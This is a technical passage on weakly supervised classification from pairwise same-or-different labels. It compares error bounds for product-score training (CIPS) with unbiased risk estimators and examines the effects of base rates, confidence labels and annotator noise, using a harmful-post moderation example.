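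The published form has the advantage of holding without any knowledge of R*, and it is the best possible conversion of that kind. For example, if E = 0.03, the Bayes error is 37.8% and the classifier is guessing, then the excess error is 12.2 percentage points, and √(E/2) is also 12.2%. A bound that covers every possible Bayes error can't avoid the square root. A developer who knows that labels are fairly predictable can get a tighter bound, and needs only an upper limit on R*. The measured error of any existing classifier that uses the same features provides one, apart from sampling error, because the Bayes error can't be higher than that classifier's true error.

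The function ψ is also a worst case, because it allows for pairs whose answer is almost a coin flip. If the labels have no noise, every pair that the classifier gets wrong has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. The pair error is then at most the average loss divided by 0.69, with no square root, and the estimation part of the logistic bound also shrinks like m^(−1/2).

Low noise can make the excess risk under the hinge loss shrink even faster. Zhou, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization analysis with deep ReLU networks for metric and similarity learning*, studied networks that predict pair answers, trained on every pair from n labelled items. The basic argument gives an estimation error of order n^(−1/2). They assumed that few pairs have answers close to 50/50 and that label probabilities vary smoothly with the features, and obtained rates for the total error that approach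 1/n as both conditions become stronger. Under weaker conditions, having more features slows learning. With ten features, label probabilities that have two bounded derivatives, and a moderate noise condition (θ = 1 in their notation), the rate is n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

Their network needn't correspond to any classifier of single items, so the identity doesn't apply to it directly. If a single-item classifier achieved such a rate on pairs, the linear conversion would preserve the rate, while the published conversion would halve its exponent.

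### What 100,000 pairs would guarantee

Suppose a developer trains with the hinge loss on 100,000 random pairs. The scores lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1/√m, and the approximation error and the Bayes error are both zero. Take δ = 0.05 and assume that class assignment succeeds, so r = 0. The largest possible loss is C = 2, reached when the scores confidently predict the wrong answer. The terms inside the brackets are then

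4/√100,000 + 2√(2 log 40 / 100,000) = 0.0126 + 0.0172 = 0.0298.

For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ leaves this figure unchanged, so the pair error is at most about 3.0%. The published conversion then bounds the pointwise error at √(0.0298/2), or 12.2%. With the same data and assumptions, the exact identity gives a bound of ½ − ½√(1 − 0.0597), or 1.5%.

| Training pairs | Limit on pair error | Published form | Exact identity |
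|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.8% | 38.6% | 18.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 0.5% |

To guarantee 1.5% with the published form, the developer would need about 420 million pairs.

The same calculation for 100,000 absolute labels gives a limit of 3.0%, twice the figure for pairs. One reason is that each pair contains two posts, so annotators read 200,000 posts for the pairs and only 100,000 for the absolute labels. Both figures are also upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't show that training on pairs leads to fewer mistakes.

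When the labels are noisy, the pair term stays the same but the conversion becomes less favourable:

| Bayes error | Excess error, exact identity | Excess error of a guessing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 40% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 30% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 40% | no guarantee | 10% |

The published form gives 12.2% in every row, which in the last row is worse than guessing.

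These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the approximation error is zero. With noiseless labels, the hinge loss on a pair is zero only if the product of the two scores has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, every item must therefore score exactly 1 or −1, which is rare with a linear score function. If scores can instead range from −3 to 3, and even the items nearest the boundary have scores of at least 1 in absolute value, then κ for a linear score becomes 9/√m and the largest loss becomes 10. With 100,000 pairs, the bound on pair error rises to 20%, and the bound on pointwise error becomes 31.6% in the published form and 11.3% by the exact identity. For comparison, a program that flags nothing on the gardening forum has an error of 11%.

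### When the approximation error can't reach zero

A more flexible family of score functions normally has a smaller approximation error, but in the proof of Theorem 3 the choice of loss also matters. The theorem's statement defines the lowest possible loss over all score functions f for single items. The proof that ψ works for pairs instead finds the lowest loss separately for each pair, as if the product z could take any value there.

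For some losses the two definitions agree. With the hinge loss, the best z for a pair is +1 if "same" is the likelier answer and −1 otherwise, as Zhou and colleagues also show, with the sign reversed because they score distance instead of similarity. For two classes, this is the product of the items' own best labels. With the squared loss, the best z is 2q − 1. If η and η′ are the probabilities that the two items are harmful, then

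2q − 1 = (2η − 1)(2η′ − 1),

which is again a product of one number for each item.

With the logistic loss, the best z is the log-odds of "same", log(q/(1 − q)), which generally isn't a product of one score for each post. Suppose the posts on a forum fall into four equally common kinds, which annotators call harmful with probability 99%, 60%, 40% and 1%. Two posts of the first kind have the same label 98% of the time, so the log-odds are 3.90. The log-odds are 0.080 for two posts of the second kind, and 0.397 for one post of the first kind and one of the second. To match the first two figures, the scores for the two kinds would have to be √3.90 = 1.98 and √0.080 = 0.28. Their product is 0.56, which is higher than the 0.397 needed for the mixed pair.

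The best compromise has an average loss only about 0.00005 above the pair-by-pair minimum, and every score has the correct sign, so the classifier has no excess error. But ψ⁻¹ turns that 0.00005 into a pair error of about 1%, and the published conversion turns the 1% into 7 percentage points. Even with unlimited pairs, the bound would never fall below 7 points. The exact identity lowers this floor to about 0.8 points.

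Noiseless labels avoid this problem, but the logistic loss then keeps falling as the scores grow, so any fixed limit on their size leaves some approximation error. If no score can exceed 1, the loss on a pair is at least log(1 + 1/e), or 0.31, which alone makes the bound useless. Allowing scores up to 3 reduces this minimum loss to about 0.0001 but also increases κ and C, as it did for the hinge loss.

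Waida and Kanamori note that Theorem 3 doesn't prove consistency, i.e. that the classifier's error approaches the Bayes error as the number of pairs grows. For a fixed family, the bound approaches a floor set by the approximation error. To remove this floor, the developer has to let the family grow with the data, but slowly enough that κ keeps shrinking.

Waida and Kanamori analysed a growing family of networks for a different kind of pair data, in which "different" pairs are independent draws and may belong to the same class. They measured error as the share of items that fall on the wrong side of a smooth boundary. In the least noisy case, with K features and a boundary of smoothness α, this error shrinks like n^(−α/(α + K − 1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten features and α = 1, that is n^(−1/10). They obtained this rate by restricting the search to networks already close to the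 right answer, because pairs alone don't determine which class each region belongs to. A developer who doesn't know the answer couldn't impose that restriction directly.

### Whether m labels are worth m² pairs

Bao's team defended the m^(−1/4) rate by pointing out that m absolute labels can generate about m² pair answers, since the product of any two labels is a pair answer. Substituting m² for m turns m^(−1/4) into m^(−1/2), the rate for ordinary training.

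The argument doesn't help when annotators judge pairs directly, because comparing 100,000 random pairs requires them to give 100,000 answers and read up to 200,000 items. A team could derive 100,000 pair answers from absolute labels for only 448 items, but a team that already has those labels can train on them in the ordinary way.

Another problem is that pairs that share an item aren't statistically independent. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, where the rate is expected to hold anyway. But *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) gives an excess pair risk of order 1/√N for N items, even though they form about N² pairs. Nong and Ledent explain such rates by noting that N items can form only about N/k non-overlapping groups of size k, or N/2 non-overlapping pairs.

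If the pair term shrinks like N^(−1/2), the published square-root conversion slows it to N^(−1/4), and the defence fails even for generated pairs. The linear conversion keeps the rate at N^(−1/2). Bao's team was therefore right that training on generated pairs can match the ordinary rate, but because of the identity rather than the number of pairs. This would also fit their experiment on handwritten digits, where the error fell faster with the number of pairs than they expected.

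### When training stops short of the minimum

Theorem 3 assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, which gradient descent may miss. If the final training loss is ε above the minimum, the same proof works with ε added inside the brackets. In the example with 100,000 pairs, an ε of 0.03 would raise the limit on pair error from 3% to 6%. The developer doesn't know ε because nobody has found the true minimum. But the loss can't be negative, so ε is at most the final training loss.

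A more direct argument avoids the minimum altogether. The limit on sampling error holds for every function in the family at once, including whichever one the training happens to find. The hinge loss is also at least 1 on any pair that the classifier gets wrong. The true pair error is therefore at most

training hinge loss + 2Lκ + C√(log(2/δ)/(2m₁)).

In the example, the last two terms sum to 0.015. If training stops at a loss of 0.05, the pair error is at most 6.5%, and by the identity the clustering error is at most 3.4%. This bound limits the classifier's total error instead of its excess over the Bayes error, so it stays high when the labels are noisy. But the developer can use it without knowing the approximation error, the Bayes error or how close training came to the best possible fit.

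## Estimating a classifier's ordinary error from pairs

The product-score method first learns a boundary, then determines which side is harmful. An older approach uses the pair answers to estimate a classifier's pointwise error directly, then trains the classifier by minimising that estimate. It relies on an unbiased risk estimator, a formula that is computed from indirect labels and whose average equals the ordinary pointwise risk. The published error bounds for this approach shrink faster than the published bound for CIPS, but the formulas require the base rate and fail when the two classes are equally common.

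### A pair answer as a noisy label

A random partner is benign with probability 1 − π, and T is then the opposite of the post's own label. T is therefore the post's label, flipped with probability 1 − π. The noise is symmetric because a flip is equally likely for harmful and benign posts. At a base rate of 5%, T differs from the post's label 95% of the time, so −T is a label with only 5% noise.

The rate Q at which a classifier disagrees with T was the basis of class assignment in CIPS. It also gives the error itself. Solving Q = πR + (1 − π)(1 − R) for R gives

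R_point = (Q − (1 − π)) / (2π − 1).

For example, a classifier with Q = 0.86 at a base rate of 5% has an error of (0.86 − 0.95)/(−0.9) = 10%. The division multiplies any sampling error in Q by 1/|2π − 1|. This factor is 1.11 at a base rate of 5% and 1.28 at the gardening forum's 11%, but it rises to 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

The penalty is small when harm is rare, but 5% noise is still a lot if only 5% of posts are harmful. At that rate, about 9.5% of random pairs get the answer "different". Each of these pairs contains one harmful post and one benign one, but −T marks both as harmful, so half of the posts it marks as harmful are benign.

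The same arithmetic explains why the formula fails at a base rate of one half. The formula uses only the answer each post's pair received and does not use which posts were paired. It therefore compares two pools of posts, those from "same" pairs and those from "different" pairs. At a base rate of 5%, 0.28% of the first pool and 50% of the second are harmful. At a base rate of 50%, half of each pool is harmful, so the pools are indistinguishable. Product-score training can still separate the classes because it scores both posts in a pair together.

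### From an error estimate to a training method

For training, the error count has to give way to a surrogate loss ℓ(z, t), where z is the score and t the label. The correction for noise is

L(z, t) = [π ℓ(z, t) − (1 − π) ℓ(z, −t)] / (2π − 1).

If we average L(z, T) over the random partner, the wrong-label terms cancel and leave ℓ(z, Y), the loss on the true label. Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*, built their estimator from this corrected loss:

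R(f) = π_S · E_same[L(f(X), +1)] + π_D · E_diff[L(f(X), −1)].

Here π_S = π² + (1 − π)² is the share of "same" answers, π_D = 2π(1 − π) is the share of "different" answers, and each average runs over both posts in a pair. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023) restates the formula and also requires the class shares to differ. When 5% of posts are harmful, a post from a "different" pair contributes 1.056 times its loss when labelled harmful, minus 0.056 times its loss when labelled benign. For a post from a "same" pair, the two weights are swapped.

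The 2018 method of Bao and colleagues needs no "different" answers. Random pairs are a mixture of "same" and "different" pairs, so the average over the "different" ones can be found by subtracting the "same" ones from the whole pool. Unlabelled posts represent the whole pool:

R(f) = π_S · E_same[ (ℓ(f(X), +1) − ℓ(f(X), −1)) / (2π − 1) ] + E_pool[L(f(X), −1)].

Both papers bound the excess surrogate risk, measured from the best score function in the developer's family. For n_S "same" pairs and n_D "different" pairs, Shimada's group obtained

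excess surrogate risk ≤ K/|2π − 1| · ( π_S/√(2n_S) + π_D/√(2n_D) ),

where K depends on the loss, the family and δ. If the pairs are random and there are m of them in total, the bracket is roughly 1/√m or less. With n_U unlabelled posts, the bracket for the 2018 method is 2π_S/√(2n_S) + 1/√n_U.

The √(2n_S) in both bounds comes from treating the two posts in a "same" pair as independent draws. They aren't independent, because if one is harmful, so is the other. Counting each pair as a single observation replaces 2n_S with n_S and 2n_D with n_D, which multiplies the pair terms by √2 but leaves the rate unchanged.

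"Different" answers are especially useful when harm is rare. At a base rate of 5%, 10,000 random pairs include about 9,050 "same" pairs and 950 "different" pairs. Although there are far fewer "different" pairs, their term in the bracket is only 0.0022, compared with 0.0067 for the "same" pairs. Shimada and colleagues also derived an estimator from "different" pairs and unlabelled posts. With a million unlabelled posts, its bracket is 0.0054, compared with 0.0089 for the estimator that uses both kinds of pair and 0.0145 for the one that uses "same" pairs and unlabelled posts. A platform has plenty of unlabelled posts, but its annotators would still have to judge all 10,000 pairs to find the 950 "different" ones.

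For linear scores, this approach can avoid the non-convexity of CIPS. The corrected loss subtracts one convex function from another, and the result is not normally convex. But if the loss satisfies ℓ(z, +1) − ℓ(z, −1) = −z, the subtracted part is linear, so the corrected loss is convex. The logistic loss and a suitably scaled squared loss both meet this condition, and with the squared loss the best weights have an exact formula. The ordinary hinge loss doesn't meet it, but a variant called the double hinge loss does.

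### Finding the base rate from the pairs

The formulas need π, which developers may not know. Shimada's group estimated it from the share of "same" answers. Since π_S − π_D = (1 − 2π)² and the two shares add up to 1,

(1 − 2π)² = 2π_S − 1.

The square root can have either sign, so base rates of 5% and 95% still fit the answers equally well. If the developer picks the wrong sign, every L(z, t) becomes L(z, −t), and training produces the swapped classifier.

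The estimate is accurate when one class is rare. With 1,000 pairs and a true base rate of 5%, its standard error is about half a percentage point. At a base rate of 45%, the standard error is about 8 points. In more than a third of samples at that rate, fewer than half the answers are "same", so the right side of the equation is negative and there is no solution. A developer with only "same" pairs can't estimate the base rate by counting answers. For that case, Bao's group compared the posts in the pairs with the unlabelled pool, using methods that estimate the proportion of one distribution in another.

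Bao and colleagues distinguish three levels of prior knowledge about π. A developer who knows π exactly can separate the classes and name them. One who knows only which class is larger can do both after estimating π from the data. One who knows nothing about π can still estimate it, but can only separate the classes. Class assignment in CIPS also requires knowing which class is larger.

In some cases the exact value of π doesn't affect training. The estimated error is a linear function of Q, so when most posts are benign, the classifier with the highest Q has the lowest estimated error for any π below one half that the developer enters. The same is true of any loss for which ℓ(z, +1) + ℓ(z, −1) is constant, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(yz)), if the pairs are random and weighted equally. For the logistic and hinge losses, a wrong π can change which classifier has the lowest estimated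 loss.

### Graded answers

An annotator may be able to say more than "same" or "different". *Learning from Similarity-Confidence Data* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs with a similarity confidence s, the probability that the two items share a class. A developer could obtain s by averaging several annotators' answers. The researchers also wanted to protect privacy, because a definite answer about a pair reveals one person's label to anyone who knows the other's.

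Their estimator weights each item's loss as harmful by (s − (1 − π))/(2π − 1) and its loss as benign by (π − s)/(2π − 1). These are the weights in Shimada's formula, averaged over the random answer T. Using the confidence s therefore removes the noise from uncertain labels, but not the noise from the partner's random class. Both the estimator and its m^(−1/2) bound still divide by 2π − 1. The average of s estimates π_S, so it also gives the base rate, up to swapping π and 1 − π.

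Confidence can't make up for a lack of "different" pairs. Cao and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator from only "same" pairs and their confidences, then proved that minimising its error count puts every item in the larger class whenever every confidence is at least as high as that class's share. On a forum where most posts are benign, the classifier would then flag nothing.

The confidence difference that Wang and colleagues advocate avoids the division. Let η and η′ be the probabilities that items x and x′ are harmful, and let c = η′ − η. Their estimator gives weight π − c to the loss computed with x labelled harmful. The average of η′ over random partners is π, so the average weight is η, which is the correct weight. The method works at any base rate, including one half, because the sign of c shows which item is more likely to be harmful and the average of η′ is known. It still requires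 π, and the annotator must supply a number for c.

Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference*, combined the two kinds of number. One of their estimators is a weighted average of the two existing ones, so it inherits the failure at one half. The other gives the loss of x as harmful the weight

2π(π − c) + (1 − π) − s.

Averaging over the partner again leaves η, with no division by 2π − 1. The March 2026 version proves an m^(−1/2) bound that holds at every base rate. But the confidence difference alone already achieved this, so s adds information about each pair but is not needed to identify the classes.

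The analysis also covers a wrong base rate. If the developer enters 6% when the true rate is 5%, the bound grows by at least 0.12 times the largest possible loss, and more data doesn't reduce this increase. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual effect of the mistake could be much smaller.

### Comparisons

Pcomp, short for pairwise comparison classification, is a 2021 method by Feng and others that learns from comparisons alone. Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Learning from Similarity/Dissimilarity and Pairwise Comparison*, give its estimator. If x is the item judged more harmful and x′ the other, each pair contributes

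ℓ(f(x), +1) − π ℓ(f(x), −1) + ℓ(f(x′), −1) − (1 − π) ℓ(f(x′), +1).

The Pcomp estimate does not divide by 2π − 1, because its two pools differ even when the classes are balanced. At a base rate of one half, the Pcomp model implies that two-thirds of the items ranked first are harmful, compared with one-third of those ranked second.

Those shares depend on an unusual sampling rule, which draws ordered pairs at random and discards every pair with a benign item first and a harmful one second. An annotator who put all the pairs in order would reverse those pairs instead of discarding them. The shares would then be three-quarters and one-quarter, and the estimator would be biased. Other weights suit this procedure, and they don't require dividing by 2π − 1 either. For the loss as harmful, the weights are (1 + π)/2 on the first item and −(1 − π)/2 on the second. For the loss as benign, they are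 −π/2 on the first and (2 − π)/2 on the second.

Both sets of weights assume that the order of two items in the same class is random. If annotators always rank a death threat above a mild insult, too many of the items ranked first will be death threats, and the estimate will be biased again.

Tate's group combined comparisons with same-or-different answers in two ways. The first averages the two separate estimators, which keeps the result unbiased if the pairs follow Pcomp's sampling rule. The second is a coupled formula whose weights depend on both answers at once. In March 2026 the group called this formula unbiased and gave an m^(−1/2) bound for it. In the latest version, retitled *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, they call it an objective and no longer describe it as unbiased.

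A short calculation supports the change. Let a be the share of harmful items that the classifier misses and b the share of benign items that it flags. The ordinary error is πa + (1 − π)b. If the annotators order every "different" pair correctly and order "same" pairs at random, the coupled formula with the error count averages

(1 + π)a + (2 − π)b − 1.

For a perfect classifier this is −1 instead of 0. At a base rate of 5%, a one-point rise in b also adds 19 times as much to ordinary error as a one-point rise in a, but less than twice as much to the coupled formula. Minimising the formula therefore favours classifiers that flag more. A developer who worries mainly about missed threats might prefer that, but the March guarantee of convergence to the lowest ordinary risk doesn't hold.

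### When the estimated risk turns negative

An unbiased estimate can be negative even though the true risk can't. At a base rate of 5%, a perfect classifier disagrees with T whenever the partner is benign, so Q is the share of benign posts in the sample. With 1,000 pairs, we expect 1,900 of the 2,000 posts to be benign. If 1,910 are, Q is 0.955 and the estimated error is −0.6%. About half of all samples would give a negative estimate.

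This does little harm when a developer is only measuring the error of a finished classifier, but it can ruin training. With the logistic loss, a post from a "same" pair contributes 1.056 ℓ(z, −1) − 0.056 ℓ(z, +1). As z becomes very negative, the first term approaches zero and the second keeps falling. The contribution is −1.1 at z = −20 and −11 at z = −200. In the true average, similar posts in "different" pairs offset this decrease. But a large network can memorise each training post separately and lower the estimate indefinitely without classifying new posts any better. Cao's group saw this in two image experiments, where the loss on test images began to rise at about the time the training estimate fell below zero.

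The usual correction splits the estimate into a part for harmful items and a part for benign items. The true average of each part can't be negative, so a negative estimate must come from sampling error. Developers can replace it with zero or with its absolute value. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but Cao's group proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the number of pairs grows, if both true averages are above zero. The m^(−1/2) rate therefore still holds. In their experiments, the correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 66% to 85%.

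The correction can also do damage if the true average is negative. The coupled formula of Tate and colleagues averages −1 for a perfect classifier, which may be why the absolute-value correction lowered its accuracy on all eight of their datasets.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, replace the estimate instead of correcting it. Their method requires a loss for which ℓ(z, +1) + ℓ(z, −1) is a constant c. If every item in a pool with a known share of harmful items is labelled harmful, a perfect classifier's average loss on that pool is c times the share of benign items. Training minimises the absolute difference between the classifier's average loss and this target, summed over the pools. The objective can't be negative, and it is zero for a perfect classifier.

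Pair answers give two pools of posts, "same" and "different". A classifier's error count on the "different" pool is zero whenever its error rates a and b are equal. For the count on the "same" pool to be zero as well, both rates must be zero, unless the base rate is one half. In that case the two pools impose the same condition, which a coin flip meets as well as a perfect classifier does. The method therefore removes the negative values but still fails when the classes are balanced. The proof also requires noiseless labels, and neither the hinge loss nor the logistic loss satisfies the condition on c.

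Reading T as a noisy label suggests a simpler remedy. When harm is in the minority, a developer can label each post in a pair −T and train in the ordinary way, with a loss that can't be negative. The label noise pulls each post's probability of being harmful towards one half, since

P(−T = +1 | x) − ½ = (1 − 2π)(η − ½),

but never across it. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best one for the true labels, and its excess error is the excess error on the noisy labels divided by 1 − 2π. This needs no value for π, only the knowledge that harm is in the minority. A small family of score functions may still fit the noisy labels differently from the true ones, and a large network can still memorise wrong labels.

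### Which method has the better guarantee

The estimators' m^(−1/2) rate is for surrogate risk, whereas the published CIPS rates are for classification error. Converted to classification error, the estimators' rate is m^(−1/2) with the hinge and double hinge losses and m^(−1/4) with the squared and logistic losses. The exact identity gives the same rates for product scores. The estimators appear better because the last step of the published CIPS proof is loose.

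Product-score training has a constant factor of at most 1/(1 − 2R*), while the estimators have a factor of 1/|1 − 2π|. The first factor is never larger than the second, because the Bayes error R* can't exceed the error of a program that puts every item in the larger class, which is the smaller of π and 1 − π. But product scores have a wider range than single scores, which raises the other terms of the bound.

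The earlier example with 100,000 pairs and the hinge loss shows both effects. The estimator also requires the exact base rate, and the product-score figures apply only if class assignment succeeds.

| Base rate | Estimator, scores from −1 to 1 | Product scores, same range | Estimator, scores from −3 to 3 | Product scores, same range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| 11% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
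| 25% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 1.5% | 36.2% | 11.3% |
| 50% | no limit | 1.5%, classes unnamed | no limit | 11.3%, classes unnamed |

With the wider scores, the estimator has the tighter bound when harm is rare, and product scores have it from a base rate of about 18% upwards. Developers choosing between the two methods also have to consider how each one behaves in training:

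| | Unbiased estimators from same-or-different answers | Product scores (CIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the pairs | independent items; T is the product of the labels | the same |
| Knowledge of the base rate | its value, given or estimated, and which class is larger | only which class is larger, or a few absolute labels |
| Published rate | m^(−1/2) for surrogate risk | m^(−1/4) for error with the hinge loss, m^(−1/8) with the logistic loss |
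| Rate for error after the best conversion | m^(−1/2) for hinge-type losses, m^(−1/4) for smooth ones | the same, if the Bayes error is well below one half |
| Nearly balanced classes | the bound grows without limit | the boundary is unaffected, but naming the classes takes absolute labels |
| Rare harm | a penalty factor of 1.11 at a base rate of 5% | no base-rate penalty, and few pairs needed to name the classes |
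| Class assignment | built into the formula | a separate step |
| Training difficulties | negative estimates with flexible models; convex for linear scores with a suitable loss | generally non-convex, but the loss can't be negative |

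## What wrong answers and reused items do to the guarantee

The guarantees for CIPS and for the unbiased estimators assume that T is the product of the two true labels and that every item is a fresh random draw. Annotators break the first assumption when they answer wrongly, and developers break the second when they put an item in more than one pair. Random mistakes raise the number of pairs developers need. A consistent difference between the annotators and the policy does more damage, because extra pairs don't reduce the error it causes.

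### Wrong answers and wrong labels

Dan, Bao and Sugiyama (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data*, modelled two sources of error. Under pairing corruption, an annotator compares two items directly and sometimes misjudges them, answering "different" for pairs from the same class at a rate ρ_S and "same" for pairs from different classes at a rate ρ_D. Under labelling corruption, the errors are in the labels of individual items. A harmful item gets the label "benign" at a rate ρ₊, a benign item gets the label "harmful" at a rate ρ₋, and the pair answer is then derived correctly from the two labels. Their example is a survey in which some respondents lie about themselves and a moderator turns the replies into pairs to protect privacy.

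If each label is wrong with probability e, the pair answer is wrong when exactly one of the two labels is:

q = 2e(1 − e).

Labels that are wrong 10% of the time therefore give pair answers that are wrong 18% of the time. When every item appears in only one pair, mislabelling 10% of posts and misjudging 18% of pairs produce the same pattern of answers, so nobody could tell from the data which of the two the annotators are doing.

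### Equal error rates

Suppose that every pair answer is wrong with the same probability q, which is below one half. A classifier disagrees with the recorded answer if the classifier is wrong and the annotator right, or the other way round. Adding the two probabilities gives

noisy pair error = R_pair(1 − q) + (1 − R_pair)q = q + (1 − 2q)R_pair.

If a share q of the answers is wrong, a perfect classifier would disagree with that share. Pair error measured on the noisy answers rises with true pair error, so the best classifier on noisy answers is also the best on correct ones. But the noise shrinks every difference in pair error between classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2q. If training brings the noisy pair error to within B of its minimum, the true pair error is within B/(1 − 2q) of its own minimum. With the hinge loss, B shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of pairs, so restoring the original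 guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many pairs.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, which uses 100,000 pairs, the hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1. It assumes that the true labels are noiseless and that class assignment succeeds.

| Wrong pair answers | Limit on pair error | Limit on pointwise error, exact identity | Pairs needed to restore the clean guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
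| 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 100,000 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 156,000 |
| 25.5% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 416,000 |
| 40% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 2.5 million |
| 45% | 29.8% | 18.2% | 10 million |

With the logistic and squared losses, wrong answers increase the number of pairs needed more sharply, because the general limit on pair error shrinks only like m^(−1/4). The number needed grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − 2q), so 25.5% wrong answers would require 17 times as many pairs instead of about four times as many.

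Class assignment also still works when the error rates are equal, because Q − ½ shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. However, it needs more pairs. At a base rate of 5%, identifying the harmful side for a classifier with a 10% error takes 18 pairs with no wrong answers and 74 when 25.5% of answers are wrong.

Estimates of the base rate are more sensitive to wrong answers. If 5% of posts are harmful, 9.5% of random pairs are truly "different". If 10% of answers are wrong, annotators call 17.6% of pairs "different", and more than half of those "different" answers are wrong. A developer who ignores the errors and calculates the base rate from the share of "same" answers gets almost 10%, about twice the true figure.

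The unbiased estimators also need a correction. At a base rate of 5% and with 20% of answers wrong, T matches a post's own label 23% of the time instead of 5%. Dan and colleagues' loss correction in effect replaces π in Shimada's formula with this 23%. Noise thus acts like a more balanced pool, and the penalty factor rises from 1.11 to 1.85. A post from a "same" pair now contributes 1.43 times its loss as benign minus 0.43 times its loss as harmful. With correct answers, the second multiplier was 0.056. The larger subtraction makes it easier for a flexible network to push the estimate below zero.

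This correction requires the noise rate, but some losses make it unnecessary. Maheshwara and Manwani (2023), in *RoLNiP*, considered losses for which ℓ(z, +1) + ℓ(z, −1) is a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss. A wrong answer replaces a loss of ℓ with K − ℓ, so

noisy risk = qK + (1 − 2q) × clean risk,

and both risks have the same minimiser. Like the hinge and logistic losses, the squared loss doesn't satisfy the condition.

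Maheshwara and Manwani reached 81.5% accuracy on Adult, a census dataset, with the sigmoid loss when 40% of the answers were wrong. The loss correction reached 65.6% with the squared loss, even though they gave it the true noise rate. Both the loss and the method differ, so these results don't show which one caused the gap.

The version of CIPS with an exact solution has the same protection, because the unhinged loss satisfies the condition with K = 2. Equal noise changes the limit of the matrix M from μμᵀ to (1 − 2q)μμᵀ, but its top eigenvector, which is the learned boundary, keeps the same direction.

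### Unequal error rates

Annotators may overlook a subtle insult and call a mixed pair "same" more often than they call a matching pair "different". Let f be the share of posts that a classifier flags. Averaging over the two error rates gives

noisy pair error = (ρ_S + ρ_D)/2 + (1 − ρ_S − ρ_D)R_pair − ½(ρ_D − ρ_S)(2f − 1)².

The last term is zero when the rates are equal. It favours classifiers that put nearly everything in one class if ρ_D is larger, and an even split if ρ_S is larger.

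This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On the gardening forum, the insulting-word classifier flags 10% of posts and has a pointwise error of 5%, while a program that flags nothing has an error of 11%. Suppose annotators call 40% of mixed pairs "same" and 5% of matching pairs "different". The word classifier then disagrees with 16.5% of the answers, while the program that flags nothing disagrees with 15.8%. A developer who minimised noisy pair error would therefore choose the program that flags nothing.

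Methods that treat T as a noisy label for each post fail on the same example. Dan and colleagues calculated how error rates change the decision threshold. With correct answers, or with equal error rates, the best rule flags any post that is more likely harmful than benign. With the unequal rates in this example, it flags a post only if the chance of harm exceeds 91%. Posts with an insulting word are harmful 80% of the time, so the rule flags no posts.

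One remedy is to weight the answers. A post that is equally likely to be harmful or benign gets the answer "same" with probability

α = (1 − ρ_S + ρ_D)/2,

whatever the base rate. The cut-off for "same" answers should therefore be α instead of one half. Dan and colleagues achieve this by giving mistakes on "different" answers a weight of α and mistakes on "same" answers a weight of 1 − α. On the forum α is 0.675, so a mistake on a "different" answer counts about 2.1 times as much. The resulting error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ_S − ρ_D), on top of the factor 1/|2π − 1| that it has without noise.

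In their results on Adult, where 24% of people belong to the smaller class, accuracy without weighting was 81.1% when 30% of both kinds of answer were wrong. It fell to 75.9%, about the accuracy of always choosing the larger class, when the error rates were lower but unequal, at 10% for "same" pairs and 20% for "different" pairs. Weighting raised accuracy at those rates to 82.4%. The researchers chose α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out pairs.

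Maheshwara and Manwani also multiply the loss on "different" answers by a constant. Averaging directly over their noise model gives α/(1 − α), the same ratio as in the weighting method. Their published formula gives 5.5 for the forum instead of 2.1, because in the proof they equate the chance that a "same" pair gets a wrong answer with the share of wrong answers among the pairs that annotators called "different". With 5.5, the threshold would move from 91% to 10%, past the intended 50%. The overcorrection is smaller in their experiments, where the error rates were at most ten percentage points apart.

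The method for estimating the two rates trains a separate network to predict the recorded answer for a pair. It estimates ρ_S as the predicted chance of "different" for the pair with the highest predicted chance of "same", and ρ_D as the predicted chance of "same" for the pair with the highest predicted chance of "different". The method assumes that some pairs have an unmistakable answer and that annotators misjudge these as often as any others. In simulations where this was true, the estimates were within five percentage points of the real rates on five datasets.

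For the exact version of CIPS, a simpler remedy is to subtract the average from each feature before computing M. Unequal rates add (ρ_D − ρ_S)mmᵀ to the limit of M, where m is the average feature vector. Subtracting the average makes m zero, so the extra term disappears.

### Noisy pairs compared with noisy labels

An annotator may answer a same-or-different question by silently labelling both posts and checking whether the labels match. The errors then combine, and since q = 2e(1 − e),

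1 − 2q = (1 − 2e)².

By the argument already used for pairs, training on absolute labels with an error rate e needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on error-free labels to reach the same guarantee. Training on the pair answers needs 1/(1 − 2e)⁴ times as many pairs as it would without errors.

| Wrong labels | Wrong pair answers | Labels needed, relative to clean labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean pairs |
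|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 15% | 25.5% | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |
| 25% | 37.5% | 4 times | 16 times |
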